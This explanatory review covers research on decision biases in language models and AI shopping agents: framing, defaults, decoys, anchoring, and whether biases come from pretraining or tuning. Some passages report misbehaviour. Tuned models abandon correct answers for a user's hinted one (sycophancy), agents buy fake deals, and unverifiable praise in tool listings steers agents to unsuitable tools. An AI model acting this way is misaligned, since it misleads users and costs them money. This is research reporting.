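Reasoning is separate from size, and none of those twelve models had the long reasoning process that newer models use. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared reasoning models with conversational ones, which answer more directly. They gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles similar to classic ones but with different amounts.

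| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

The researchers varied the order of the options, turned the gains into losses, and asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical argument. They presented the gambles either as odds or as a list of past payoffs. Each model answered 324 versions ten times.

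The models fell into two groups by how closely their choices matched those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the higher average payoff. The correlation was 0.86 to 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for the conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For people it was 0.14. No leading model chose much like people, and the highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

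Reversing the order or switching between gain and loss wording hardly changed the reasoning models' choices but strongly affected those of the conversational models. People were closer to the reasoning models by this measure, so the conversational models were more sensitive than people to both changes. This may be partly because the human figures pool the choices of 360 people who disagreed. If a group splits evenly under both wordings, its pooled result stays the same even if every member makes a different choice.

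The gain and loss versions also described different outcomes, rather than the same outcomes in different words. In the loss version of the second pair, the chooser either loses $3,500 for certain or takes an 80% chance of losing $5,000. Someone who dislikes risk could sensibly take the certain option in both versions. The measure counts this as inconsistent, because a chooser who cares only about average payoffs would gamble for the gain and accept the certain loss. The result therefore shows that reasoning models choose the option with the better average payoff for both gains and losses, but it doesn't cleanly test for a framing effect.

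People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. In this test, the models read lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs rather than experiencing them, much as an agent reads customer reviews one by one. With lists, all the leading models chose the option with the higher average payoff less often. The drop was large for conversational models and moderate for reasoning models, though some open reasoning models also changed a great deal. People, by contrast, followed average payoffs more closely. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the text was probably not the problem.

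The researchers compared open models that differed mainly in their training, such as Qwen2.5 7B and its mathematical version. Training for mathematical reasoning consistently moved models into the reasoning group. In the Olmo 3 family, later training on preferred and rejected answers made no systematic difference. Because this result comes from a single family, it is only weak evidence against the idea that such training makes preferences human-like.

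Together with the results on the 16 questions, this suggests that training a model to reason improves the consistency of its choices more than making it larger does. Among the open models, the larger ones tended to resemble both people and the payoff maximiser more closely. But three pairs of gambles are a narrow test, and users don't always want the highest average payoff. Many people would rather have $3,500 for certain than an 80% chance of $5,000, so an agent that always took the gamble for them would be consistent but would go against their preferences.

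### Reasoning in a shop

Halimeh and colleagues tested whether reasoning also protects agents that use a shop's interface. The 3,600 agents in their simulated grocery store made 21,600 choices, each between two products of the same kind. The default nudge preselected one of the two products, and the social nudge labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Half of the agents saw the nudge on one product and half on the other, so if the nudge had no effect, the nudged product would get 50% of choices.

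The table shows the acceptance rates implied by the researchers' statistical models. The last row comes from a separate model fitted to all the data, so it is not a simple average of the other rows.

| Model | Default, no reasoning | Default, high reasoning | Satisfaction message, no reasoning | Satisfaction message, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
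| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99.7% |
| All six | 92% | 86% | 96% | 98% |

High reasoning reduced acceptance of the default from 92% to 86% and raised acceptance of the endorsed product from 96% to 98%. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects outside influence instead of removing it. They compare this with theories in which deliberation can override automatic habits, such as accepting a default, but makes people attend more closely to information about others. In the 2021 human experiment they adapted, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were only slightly less susceptible to the default. The agents responded more strongly to both nudges than the participants in that experiment did.

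The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for about two thirds of the total fall in default acceptance across the six models. With high reasoning it ignored the default completely, while the two Claude models barely changed. Reasoning reduced default acceptance from about 88% to 75% in the three larger models, but only from 94% to 93% in the three smaller ones. For the satisfaction message, the rate rose from about 92% to 96% in the smaller models and stayed at 99% in the larger ones.

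The larger models had little room to rise further, since almost all their choices already followed the message. This ceiling makes it impossible to tell whether reasoning affects only smaller models' response to endorsements. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, chose the endorsed product every time under both settings, so its results can't show whether reasoning matters. A ceiling can also conceal an influence. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, the commercial model Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 runs of an edited framing problem, but the probabilities it returned still changed strongly with the wording.

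The two nudges also differ in how much useful information they give the agent. High customer satisfaction is a good reason to choose one of two similar cartons of milk, particularly when the user has stated no preference, while a preselected box is a much weaker reason. Reasoning made the agents follow the preselection less and the satisfaction information slightly more, as the rationality view also predicts.

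Results from Jhang support this reading. Models estimated the probability that one of two everyday options was better for a person. Telling them that an option was a randomly set default had no confirmed effect, but advice from someone who had reviewed the person's circumstances shifted every model's estimate by more than 5 percentage points. In the grocery store, nobody told the agents how the shop had chosen its defaults, so they may have treated the defaults as recommendations. A harder test would give the user a reason to want the other product, such as an allergy or a tight budget, and count how often the agent still kept the default.

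The reasoning setting is also only a rough measure of how much a model reasons. In a preliminary test, high reasoning raised the models' accuracy at counting letters from 80% to 99%, so the setting has an effect, but a model may still reason only briefly about an easy choice. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) therefore measures how many tokens models use for reasoning, under four limits from 0 to 8,192, and pairs each reasoning model with a similar one that does not reason.

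### Asking for a rational choice

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be rational. Bini and colleagues began the prompt with one sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 points on belief questions, where the gain was marginally significant. Telling the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

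Longer instructions did no better than the single sentence. On three questions about risk, the researchers added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which brought no improvement. They also summarized Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people choose and added an instruction to avoid those mistakes. This lowered rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like ones by 20.

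Bini and colleagues suspect that the models had too much information to process. The summary may also have shown the models how humans answer. Bose found that naming the experiment was enough to produce framing and conformity effects in a model that otherwise showed almost none. A model can reproduce a bias described in its prompt, even when instructed to avoid it.

Other general warnings have also failed. Explaining the attraction effect did not significantly reduce the average bias in the hiring experiment, and telling shopping agents to ignore position barely helped. Instructions have worked better when they gave the model a fact it could use. Position mattered much less once the prompt said that the user was price sensitive, nudges had almost no effect when the user distrusted experts, and warning a buyer about the seller's tactic reduced its losses in negotiations. Unlike a general instruction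 such as "be rational", these facts change which choice is best or how much weight a piece of evidence deserves.

Asking models to explain their choices has mixed effects. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, most models came closer to the higher average payoff when they had to add a one-sentence explanation. A mathematical explanation often helped less. The researchers suggest that a model without training in mathematical reasoning may write a longer argument without reasoning any better. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind of explanation than with none.

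### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang tested a version of this on language models by asking for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight. In one example, the model estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its direct estimate was 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

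The method did not reliably reduce anchoring. The anchoring index for numbers from an unrelated random-number generator fell from about 0.95 to 0.34 in the small model Qwen3 8B, but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. Two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had small indices when they answered directly, so the method had little to correct. But GPT-6.1 Sol had answered many of the questions correctly in a preliminary test, so its small index is weaker evidence that it resists anchoring.

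Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the correct answer was 100%. When gpt-oss-120b gave five estimates instead of one, it underestimated the probability by about 10 percentage points more, the largest confirmed effect in the main experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved by about 4 points on the same task.

A simple calculation shows why averaging may not help. Suppose each estimate is the true value plus a shared bias b and some random error e:

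average of n estimates = true value + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

Averaging tends to cancel the random errors but leaves the bias b unchanged. If an anchor adds $30 to every estimate of a bicycle's value, the average is also $30 too high. The model writes its five estimates in sequence, with the earlier ones in its context, so their random errors are also unlikely to be independent.

Asking a model to weight its estimates can increase its bias. In a later experiment, Jhang compared asking for five estimates with asking for five estimates and their weights. Asking for weights increased the gap between answers to positive and negative wordings by 3.9 percentage points. Almost all of this increase came from the request itself, because using the weights to average the same five estimates, instead of counting them equally, changed the gap by less than 0.1 points.

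### Stating both sides of a question

A more direct remedy for framing effects is to give the model the half of the description that the seller left out. When Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities, answers to the two wordings disagreed no more than answers to repeats of the same prompt. But software can add the missing figure only when it can be calculated from the one on the page, so this doesn't work for a "best seller" label, which doesn't imply any particular sales figure.

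Another approach is to ask the question in both wordings and average the answers. In the disease-style problems, GPT-4.1 chose the certain option 100% of the time under one wording and 38% under the other. The average is 69% whichever wording the page originally used, so a seller could no longer change the result by choosing the words. But 69% may not be the right level of caution for a particular user. The disagreement is more useful than the average, because the agent can infer from it that the choice depends on an attitude to risk that only the user can supply.

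### Shuffling the order and pooling the answers

Shuffling the options works against position bias because the bias helps a different option each time, but it does not work against decoys because a decoy keeps helping the same option. Suppose a model is indifferent between the $80 speaker and the $120 speaker described earlier, and being first in the list doubles a speaker's odds against the other. Suppose also that a decoy the model never buys multiplies the odds of the $80 speaker, the target, by 1.5 wherever the decoy appears.

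| Target's share | Target first | Competitor first | Decoy first | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 67% | 33% | – | 50% |
| With decoy | 75% | 43% | 60% | 59% |

Without the decoy, the average over both orders is 50%, so the advantage of being first cancels out. With the decoy, the average is 59%, almost the same as the 60% that the decoy would produce in a model with no position bias. Shuffling the options cannot remove the decoy's effect because the decoy favours the target in every order.

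Majority voting can make the decoy more effective. Suppose the agent chooses a speaker 102 times, 17 times for each of the six possible orders of the options, and buys the one it chose most often. The target would win about 97% of these majority votes, although it gets only 59% of the individual choices. Pooling can turn a small preference that persists across orders into a nearly certain choice, whether the preference comes from the user's needs or from the decoy.

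Shuffling the products without pooling the results protects sellers more than users. It prevents any one product from always having the best position, but each purchase may still depend on where the products appeared. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) measured how much each piece of evidence contributed to a model's answer after random reordering. On one type of question with four pieces of evidence, the first piece contributed 59% in Llama 3.1 8B and 55% in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 25% under an even split.

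Pooling answers across different option orders does help when a question has a correct answer. *Hearing the Order* (2025) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about audio. The researchers asked each question several times, rotating the options through different positions, and took a majority vote. This gave higher accuracy than asking once in the original order. Rotation needs only eight runs to put each of eight products in every position once, while trying every possible order would take 40,320.

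Shuffling the options doesn't remove the effect of social cues, for the same reason it doesn't remove the effect of decoys. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, agents chose songs from newly shuffled lists, but every model's choices still changed significantly when it could see what other agents had recommended.

To remove the decoy's influence, the agent would have to compare the two speakers without the decoy in view. It could compare each pair of products separately, in both orders. Three products make three pairs, so this takes six runs, the same as showing all three products in every order. In the example, the target and the competitor would then tie at 50%, which is correct for a model that is indifferent between them. The number of runs grows quickly, and eight products, which make 28 pairs, need 56. Software could reduce that number by first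 deleting any product that is worse than another in every respect the user cares about.

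## Whether similar choices come from similar causes

Researchers study two separate questions, whether a model's bias came from people and whether the model reaches its choice as a person would. They study the first by comparing models at different stages of training, and the second by checking whether a theory of human choice predicts the details of a model's behaviour.

### Before and after tuning

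*Instructed to Bias*, by Itzhak and colleagues, was the first direct test of where models' choice biases come from. It compared base and tuned models on three biases, including the decoy effect. The decoy questions offered frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating.

The second bias was the certainty effect. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Under expected utility theory, dividing both chances by four should not reverse anyone's preference. The third was belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems" and "some gems are transparent" do not imply that some diamonds are transparent, but people often accept the argument because the conclusion is true.

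The table shows how many percentage points each bias added to the share of answers it should favour. For belief bias, this is the gain in correct answers when the conclusion's believability favoured the correct answer, compared with arguments about invented things.

| Effect in percentage points | GPT-3, base | GPT-3, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
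| Decoy, target is the dearer product | −15 | −2 | 2 | −18 | 3 | 24 |
| Decoy, target is the cheaper product | −17 | 8 | −15 | 20 | −5 | −3 |
| Certainty effect | 0 | 67 | 9 | 17 | 3 | 29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0 | 21 | −3 | 50 | 1 | 26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 4 | 65 | 3 | 39 | 5 | 31 |

The certainty effect and belief bias were larger after tuning in every model family, although the increase in T5's certainty effect was not significant. Human feedback may have added to GPT-3's certainty effect, since an intermediate version tuned without human feedback scored 24. The decoy results are much less consistent. Tuned T5 scored −18 because it already chose the more expensive product almost every time. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose it, although the decoy was the worse product.

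Base GPT-3's negative decoy scores have an even simpler explanation. It nearly always chose the last option. A model that always does so picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, averaged over all orders. Adding a decoy therefore lowers the target's share by 17 points, whatever the products are.

A base model's low score may only mean that it was not responding to the question. Base Mistral's certainty effect rose from 3 points to 31 when the prompt began with a few unrelated questions and answers showing the format. That is as large as the tuned version's effect, so Mistral apparently had the tendency before tuning. The other base models' scores stayed low with the same addition to their prompts.

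### Swapping the tuning data

Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of finetuning. They finetuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. The seeds change details such as the order of the training examples. They scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases, using a scale from −1 to 1 on which positive scores mean a shift in the human direction.

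If the biases come from tuning data, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases, whereas if they come from pretraining, models with the same base should. Four of the biases show both patterns.

| Average score | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
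| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing and belief bias depended on the base model. Anchoring also seemed to depend on it, though the differences were small. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, depended on the tuning data.

To compare whole patterns, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between points. Models with the same base were on average 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. For models with the same tuning data, the figure was 4%. The researchers also used a standard measure of how well points divide into groups, where 1 means the groups are cleanly separate and 0 means they overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, and grouping by tuning data scored 0.028. Six models that other teams had built from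 Llama 2 and Mistral followed the same pattern.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. The base model did matter more than the tuning data, but the score for grouping models by base model was only 0.104, which is close to no grouping. Chance also had a large influence on some biases. For example, OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias in three runs that differed only in the random seed.

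The experiment also explains why one model's biases differ from another's, but not why a bias resembles a human one, so it doesn't show whether models inherit their biases from people. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and the text they learned from, and any of these could account for the difference in framing.

### What later training adds

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tracked a newer OLMo model through its stages of training. They studied a simpler tendency than the classic biases, giving the same answer repeatedly when many would do. When asked for a random popular butterfly, the tuned model gave "Monarch" every time, and in 93% of versions that put the request in an everyday setting, such as choosing a picture for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of runs, but in only 13% of the everyday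 versions.

Habits that survived this rewording affected 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of training, while habits that depended on the wording grew from 8.0% to 38.9%. If choice biases behave similarly, a researcher who uses one fixed phrasing will tend to attribute them to tuning, and one who averages over hundreds of scenarios will tend to attribute them to pretraining. This could partly explain why the findings of the two studies by Itzhak's group differ.

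For some influences, though, there is strong evidence that tuning is responsible. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from a correct answer to the suggested one about 5,950 times, while the base version did so 11 times. In four of the five model families, the base model switched at most 4% as often as the tuned one.

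A base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer correct answers to abandon, so these counts may exaggerate the contrast. But Gupta and colleagues also examined the models' internal states, which carried only a weak trace of the cue in those four base models. In the tuned models, the internal states clearly separated the questions on which the model would give way from those on which it would not.

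The fifth family, Qwen2.5, was the exception. Its base model made 5,580 switches and its tuned model about 3,680. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which may have contributed to this result. A bias acquired in pretraining does not necessarily come from human text, because models now write some of the pretraining data.

Research on moral advice also points to tuning as the cause. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models endorsed inaction over action in moral dilemmas more often than people did. Most models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. The researchers traced both tendencies to the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's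 moral advice*, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1, and neither the base model nor Centaur, a version trained further on human choices from psychology experiments, shared the chatbot's strong biases. If copying people were the cause, Centaur should have been at least as biased as the chatbot.

### Copying what people reportedly chose

The inheritance view also needs an explanation of how a written record of human choices could become a model's own tendency. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested one possibility on GPT-4o and a Qwen2.5 model. They described two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Since the currencies were worth the same, choosing the larger amount reveals no preference for Tenits. Both models nevertheless became more willing to accept a guaranteed sum in Tenits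 than the same sum in Tanas. The effect was about as large as when the prompt described a real preference, such as choosing 26 Tenits over 28 Tanas.

In another experiment, the models read the abstract of one of three reviews of loss-aversion research, then accepted or refused coin tosses that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $10. For a model that accepted a possible loss of $4 but refused one of $5, the researchers averaged 6/4 and 6/5 to get a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.35. A coefficient of 1 means losses and gains count equally.

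| | Coefficient reported in the abstract | GPT-4o's coefficient | Qwen's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review finding strong loss aversion | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Review finding almost none | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Without an abstract, GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.09. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about a bias can create it in models, even when the papers call it a bias. But the researchers told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that imitated the people in the abstract was arguably following instructions. Reading a paper in a prompt is also different from learning from it in training. To show that models learn biases from the research literature, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with these papers and one without.

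### Jam as a treat or a necessity

A model might learn a bias from human text and still not choose by the same process as people. To compare the processes, researchers need a theory of human choice that makes detailed predictions. In *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (2026), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues propose that people first decide what kind of problem they face by comparing it with problems they have met before. That judgment then determines which features they attend to. Similarly, readers see the same ambiguous symbol as an A between C and T but as an H between T and E.

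A jar of jam in a supermarket aisle reminds a shopper of buying staples, so the shopper focuses on its price. The same jam in a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board reminds the shopper of a pleasant breakfast, so the shopper focuses on its quality. People also rely on familiar categories. Someone who used to be poor may still see jam mainly as an expense, even if their income and tastes now match those of a shopper who doesn't.

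Johnathan Sun, Andrei Shleifer and Yonatan Belinkov tested the theory on language models in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Shleifer is also one of the theory's four authors). In their version, the value of product j depends on its quality q and price p:

u_j = α_Q q_j − α_P p_j

α_Q and α_P are the weights, or amounts of attention, that the shopper gives to quality and price. The shopper buys the fancy jam if α_Q times the difference in quality exceeds α_P times the difference in price. In an invented example, the standard jam has a quality of 10 and costs $4, and the fancy one has a quality of 13 and costs $8.

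| Shopper sees jam as | α_Q | α_P | Value of standard jam | Value of fancy jam | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treat | 1 | 0.5 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 13 − 4 = 9 | Fancy |
| A necessity | 0.5 | 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 6.5 − 8 = −1.5 | Standard |

A simpler process could produce the same two choices. A model might always use the weights in the bottom row but add 3 points to the fancy jam whenever the word "treat" appears, because the word and the product appear together in text. The fancy jam would then win 1.5 to 1. Raising the price of the fancy jam by $1 would distinguish the two processes. If the theory is right, the jam's value falls by 1 point for a shopper who sees a necessity and by half a point for one who sees a treat. With a fixed bonus, it falls by 1 point in both cases.

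### Twelve models in the shop

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov had a model write five versions of each of 100 products, from budget to luxury, and had another model rate their quality. They paired neighbouring versions, such as a $30 graphite fishing reel and a $70 aluminium one, and asked 12 models which to buy. Each question came with either no cue or one of five kinds of cue, and each kind had a treat version and a necessity version. These are the cues for a chef's knife.

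| Kind of cue | Treat version | Necessity version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curiosity, perhaps an upgrade | Replacing a worn knife without overpaying |
| Type of shop page | Staff picks with notes on quality | Comparison page sorted by price |
| Source of the money | Gift card | Checking account |
| Justification | Small reward after a demanding project | Ordinary, practical purchase |
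| Focus | How the knife would improve cooking | How to complete the purchase |

These questions make up 8,800 trials. Another 88,000 varied the premium product's price, and 44,000 varied its quality, for about 140,000 in all. The researchers then estimated how strongly each model responded to both features:

score gap = β_H H + β_R ln r + β_HR H ln r + controls

The score gap is the model's score for the premium product minus its score for the standard one. H is 1 with a treat cue and 0 with a necessity cue. r is the factor by which the price has risen or, in the quality trials, the ratio of the two quality ratings. β_R measures the response under a necessity cue, which is negative for price and positive for quality. β_HR measures how much a treat cue changes that response. If models resemble people, β_HR should be positive for both price and quality, because a treat cue should weaken the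 negative response to price and strengthen the positive response to quality.

Every model's choices shifted in the same direction as people's, but most of the difference between choices with treat cues and choices with necessity cues came from the necessity cues. Without a cue, models already leaned towards the premium product, and their choices were 2.8 times closer to those with a treat cue than to those with a necessity cue.

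The underlying weights matched the theory far less often. The researchers could measure them in ten of the models, giving 50 combinations of model and cue. Only 26% showed the human pattern for both price and quality, and 12% showed the opposite for both. In the other 62%, the responses to price and quality grew or shrank together, as though the cue had made the model more or less responsive to everything. No model showed the human pattern with all five cues. The type of shop page produced the pattern in six of the ten models, while the reason for shopping did not produce it in any.

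The models responded systematically to price and quality. Doubling the premium product's relative price lowered its share by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised its share by 44 points.

The 26% may understate the agreement, though. Suppose a treat cue lowers a model's weight on price from 1 to 0.5 and its weight on quality from 1 to 0.8. This counts as a mismatch because quality lost weight. But quality now matters 1.6 times as much as price instead of equally, and the theory predicts a rise in this ratio.

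Models did better on the first step of the theory, deciding what kind of purchase it is. When a question without a cue followed eight example shopping problems, changing all eight examples from necessities to treats raised the premium share from 49% to 74%. The cues also had the most effect on choices about products that are neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly for pleasure, like watercolour paints, and they shifted the models' scores most when the model had been undecided. A fixed bonus could explain the product result, since any push changes more choices when the options are nearly tied. It cannot easily explain the result for scores, because it would shift them by the same amount in every case.

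More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to context. They should have been if limited attention causes this sensitivity in models, as the theory holds it does in people. The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive to the cues as the smallest, while the two larger Qwen3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive than the largest Qwen3 model. Turning on reasoning in the four Qwen3 models did not reduce the effect, and increased it in two. The cue about focus, which is practically an instruction about what to attend to, was the only one for which reasoning produced the human pattern of weights in all four.

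### From behaviour to cause

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov conclude that models and people decide by different mechanisms. No people answered the same questions, so the comparison relies on the theory and earlier studies with similar cues, and the results support the conclusion only if the theory describes people correctly. People, like the models, might not show the predicted pattern for some of these products and wordings, and then the models' failure to show it would not be a difference from people. Giving a few hundred people a sample of the questions would show whether they do.

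An agent also has a reason to respond to these cues that a person shopping alone does not. Shoppers know their own tastes, so they learn nothing about how much they value a good knife from paying with a gift card. An agent has to infer its user's tastes from what the user says, and a user who mentions replacing a knife "without overpaying" is strongly hinting that they want the cheaper one. The researchers suggest that models may be inferring what the user wants, and that this might explain why the most advanced models responded most. An agent could therefore be making a reasonable guess when its choices shift in a way that might be a bias in a person.

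Matching choices are weak evidence of a shared process. A program that stored millions of human purchases and repeated the most common one would reproduce the effect of a treat cue without weighing anything. The effect could still have a human origin despite the models' mismatched weights. Reviews and advertisements often describe expensive products as treats, and a model could learn that association from them without learning how their writers traded quality against price.

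Researchers have looked inside models to study anchoring. This can show which process a model uses, but comparing it with the human process requires measuring that process too. Psychologists can, for example, track whether a shopper's eyes rest on the price or the description. Models also have a mechanism called attention, but Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov consider its resemblance to human attention too tenuous to rely on, so they inferred the weights from choices instead.

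## What the biases mean for people who delegate choices

Most experiments on choice biases count how many choices change, but for a user it also matters how much worse the new choices are. If a "best seller" badge makes an agent choose one of two nearly identical kettles, the user loses almost nothing, even though the agent followed a weak cue. The user is worse off if the badge makes the agent buy a kettle that leaks or costs $15 more.

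### What a swayed choice costs

The expected loss from a cue combines the two:

expected loss = (rise in the chance of buying the worse product) × (how much worse it is for the user)

Suppose one of two blenders is better for the user by g dollars, counting both quality and price, and a seller puts a badge on the other one. Suppose also that each dollar of advantage adds 0.4 to the agent's score for the better blender, and the badge adds 4 to its score for the worse one. The badge's price-equivalent is then 4 / 0.4 = $10. With the badge, the agent buys the better blender with probability

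P = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 0.4g))

Removing the 4 gives the probability without the badge.

| Advantage of the better blender | Agent buys it, no badge | Agent buys it, badge on the worse one | Expected loss from the badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 2% | $0.00 |
| $1 | 60% | 3% | $0.57 |
| $5 | 88% | 12% | $3.81 |
| $8 | 96% | 31% | $5.21 |
| $10 | 98% | 50% | $4.82 |
| $20 | almost 100% | 98% | $0.35 |

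The badge changes nearly half of all choices when the blenders are equally good, but this costs the user nothing. It rarely changes the choice when the better blender has a $20 advantage. The user loses the most when the advantage is a little below the price-equivalent. If the better blender had an advantage of $1 in 60 of 100 purchases, $8 in 30 and $20 in 10, the badge would cost the user about $194 in total, and four fifths of that would come from the 30 purchases with an $8 advantage.

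The loss also depends on how the badge is placed. If it is placed at random, it will sometimes land on the better blender and help the user. When the better blender has a $5 advantage, the average loss is then about $1.61 per purchase, compared with $3.81 when the badge is always on the worse blender.

These figures assume that the agent knows what the user values. A frequent traveller might value the lighter of two laptops at $100 more than the heavier one, but an agent that doesn't know about the travel would rate them equally. Without a badge, it would pick the heavier laptop half the time, for an expected loss of $50, and a badge on the heavier laptop would raise that loss to $98. It is worth telling the agent about the travel, because a near-tie for the model is harmless only if the user is also nearly indifferent.

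*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* deliberately keeps the quality gap between products small. In its shopping tasks, the best product meets every requirement in the user's request and each rival misses exactly one, such as the preferred brand. The researchers then add a cue to one of the rivals, such as a claim of 10,000 sales in the past month. A capable model would ignore the cue and appear unbiased if the gap were larger. If there were no gap, no choice would be a mistake, and nobody could tell a biased choice from a random one.

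### Evidence of actual losses

An agent can miss a bargain because it never requests the relevant detail. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information separately. Some sessions charged a simulated $10 per request. The table shows how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight.

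| User's goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and requests were costly, the models often didn't request the package weight or the cents in the price. Listing dollars and cents separately is artificial, but models could still skip the weight when the price was a single field.

Skipping a $10 check can be sensible, since the saving on a bag of coffee is unlikely to cover it. The more useful result for a user is that the cost lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points when the goal was vague but by only 11 when it was clear. Real agents don't pay $10 to read a label, but opening another page takes time and computing power. A developer who makes an agent use fewer steps could therefore also lower its success rate, though by less, and a user could limit the drop by telling the agent what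 to compare.

Agents may also believe sellers too readily. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, an informal test for a trade magazine, Manic (2026) sent nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. If every model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. A fake discount costs the user money only if another product was a better buy, so the 37% measures how often the models were fooled more than how much users would lose. Claude Opus's result suggests that other developers could fix the problem.

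The clearest losses appear in an experiment where agents chose tools instead of products. An agent that has to send an email or search the web often picks a tool from a public directory, where each provider writes its own description. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a request and two tool listings, and made them call one of the tools. Some listings contained praise that couldn't be checked, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Each pair appeared in both orders.

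Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a forecast, raised the share only about as much as a single superlative did.

This doesn't harm the user when the two tools are equally good, so Wang also put the praise on tools that could not do the job. The table shows how often nano chose the unsuitable tool.

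| Task | Limit of unsuitable tool | Limit of suitable tool | Chosen without praise | Chosen with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| Invite 40 people | 5 people | 100 people | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 people | 3 people | 500 people | 0% | 20% |
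| Analyse 250,000 rows | 1,000 rows | 10 million rows | 3% | 13% |

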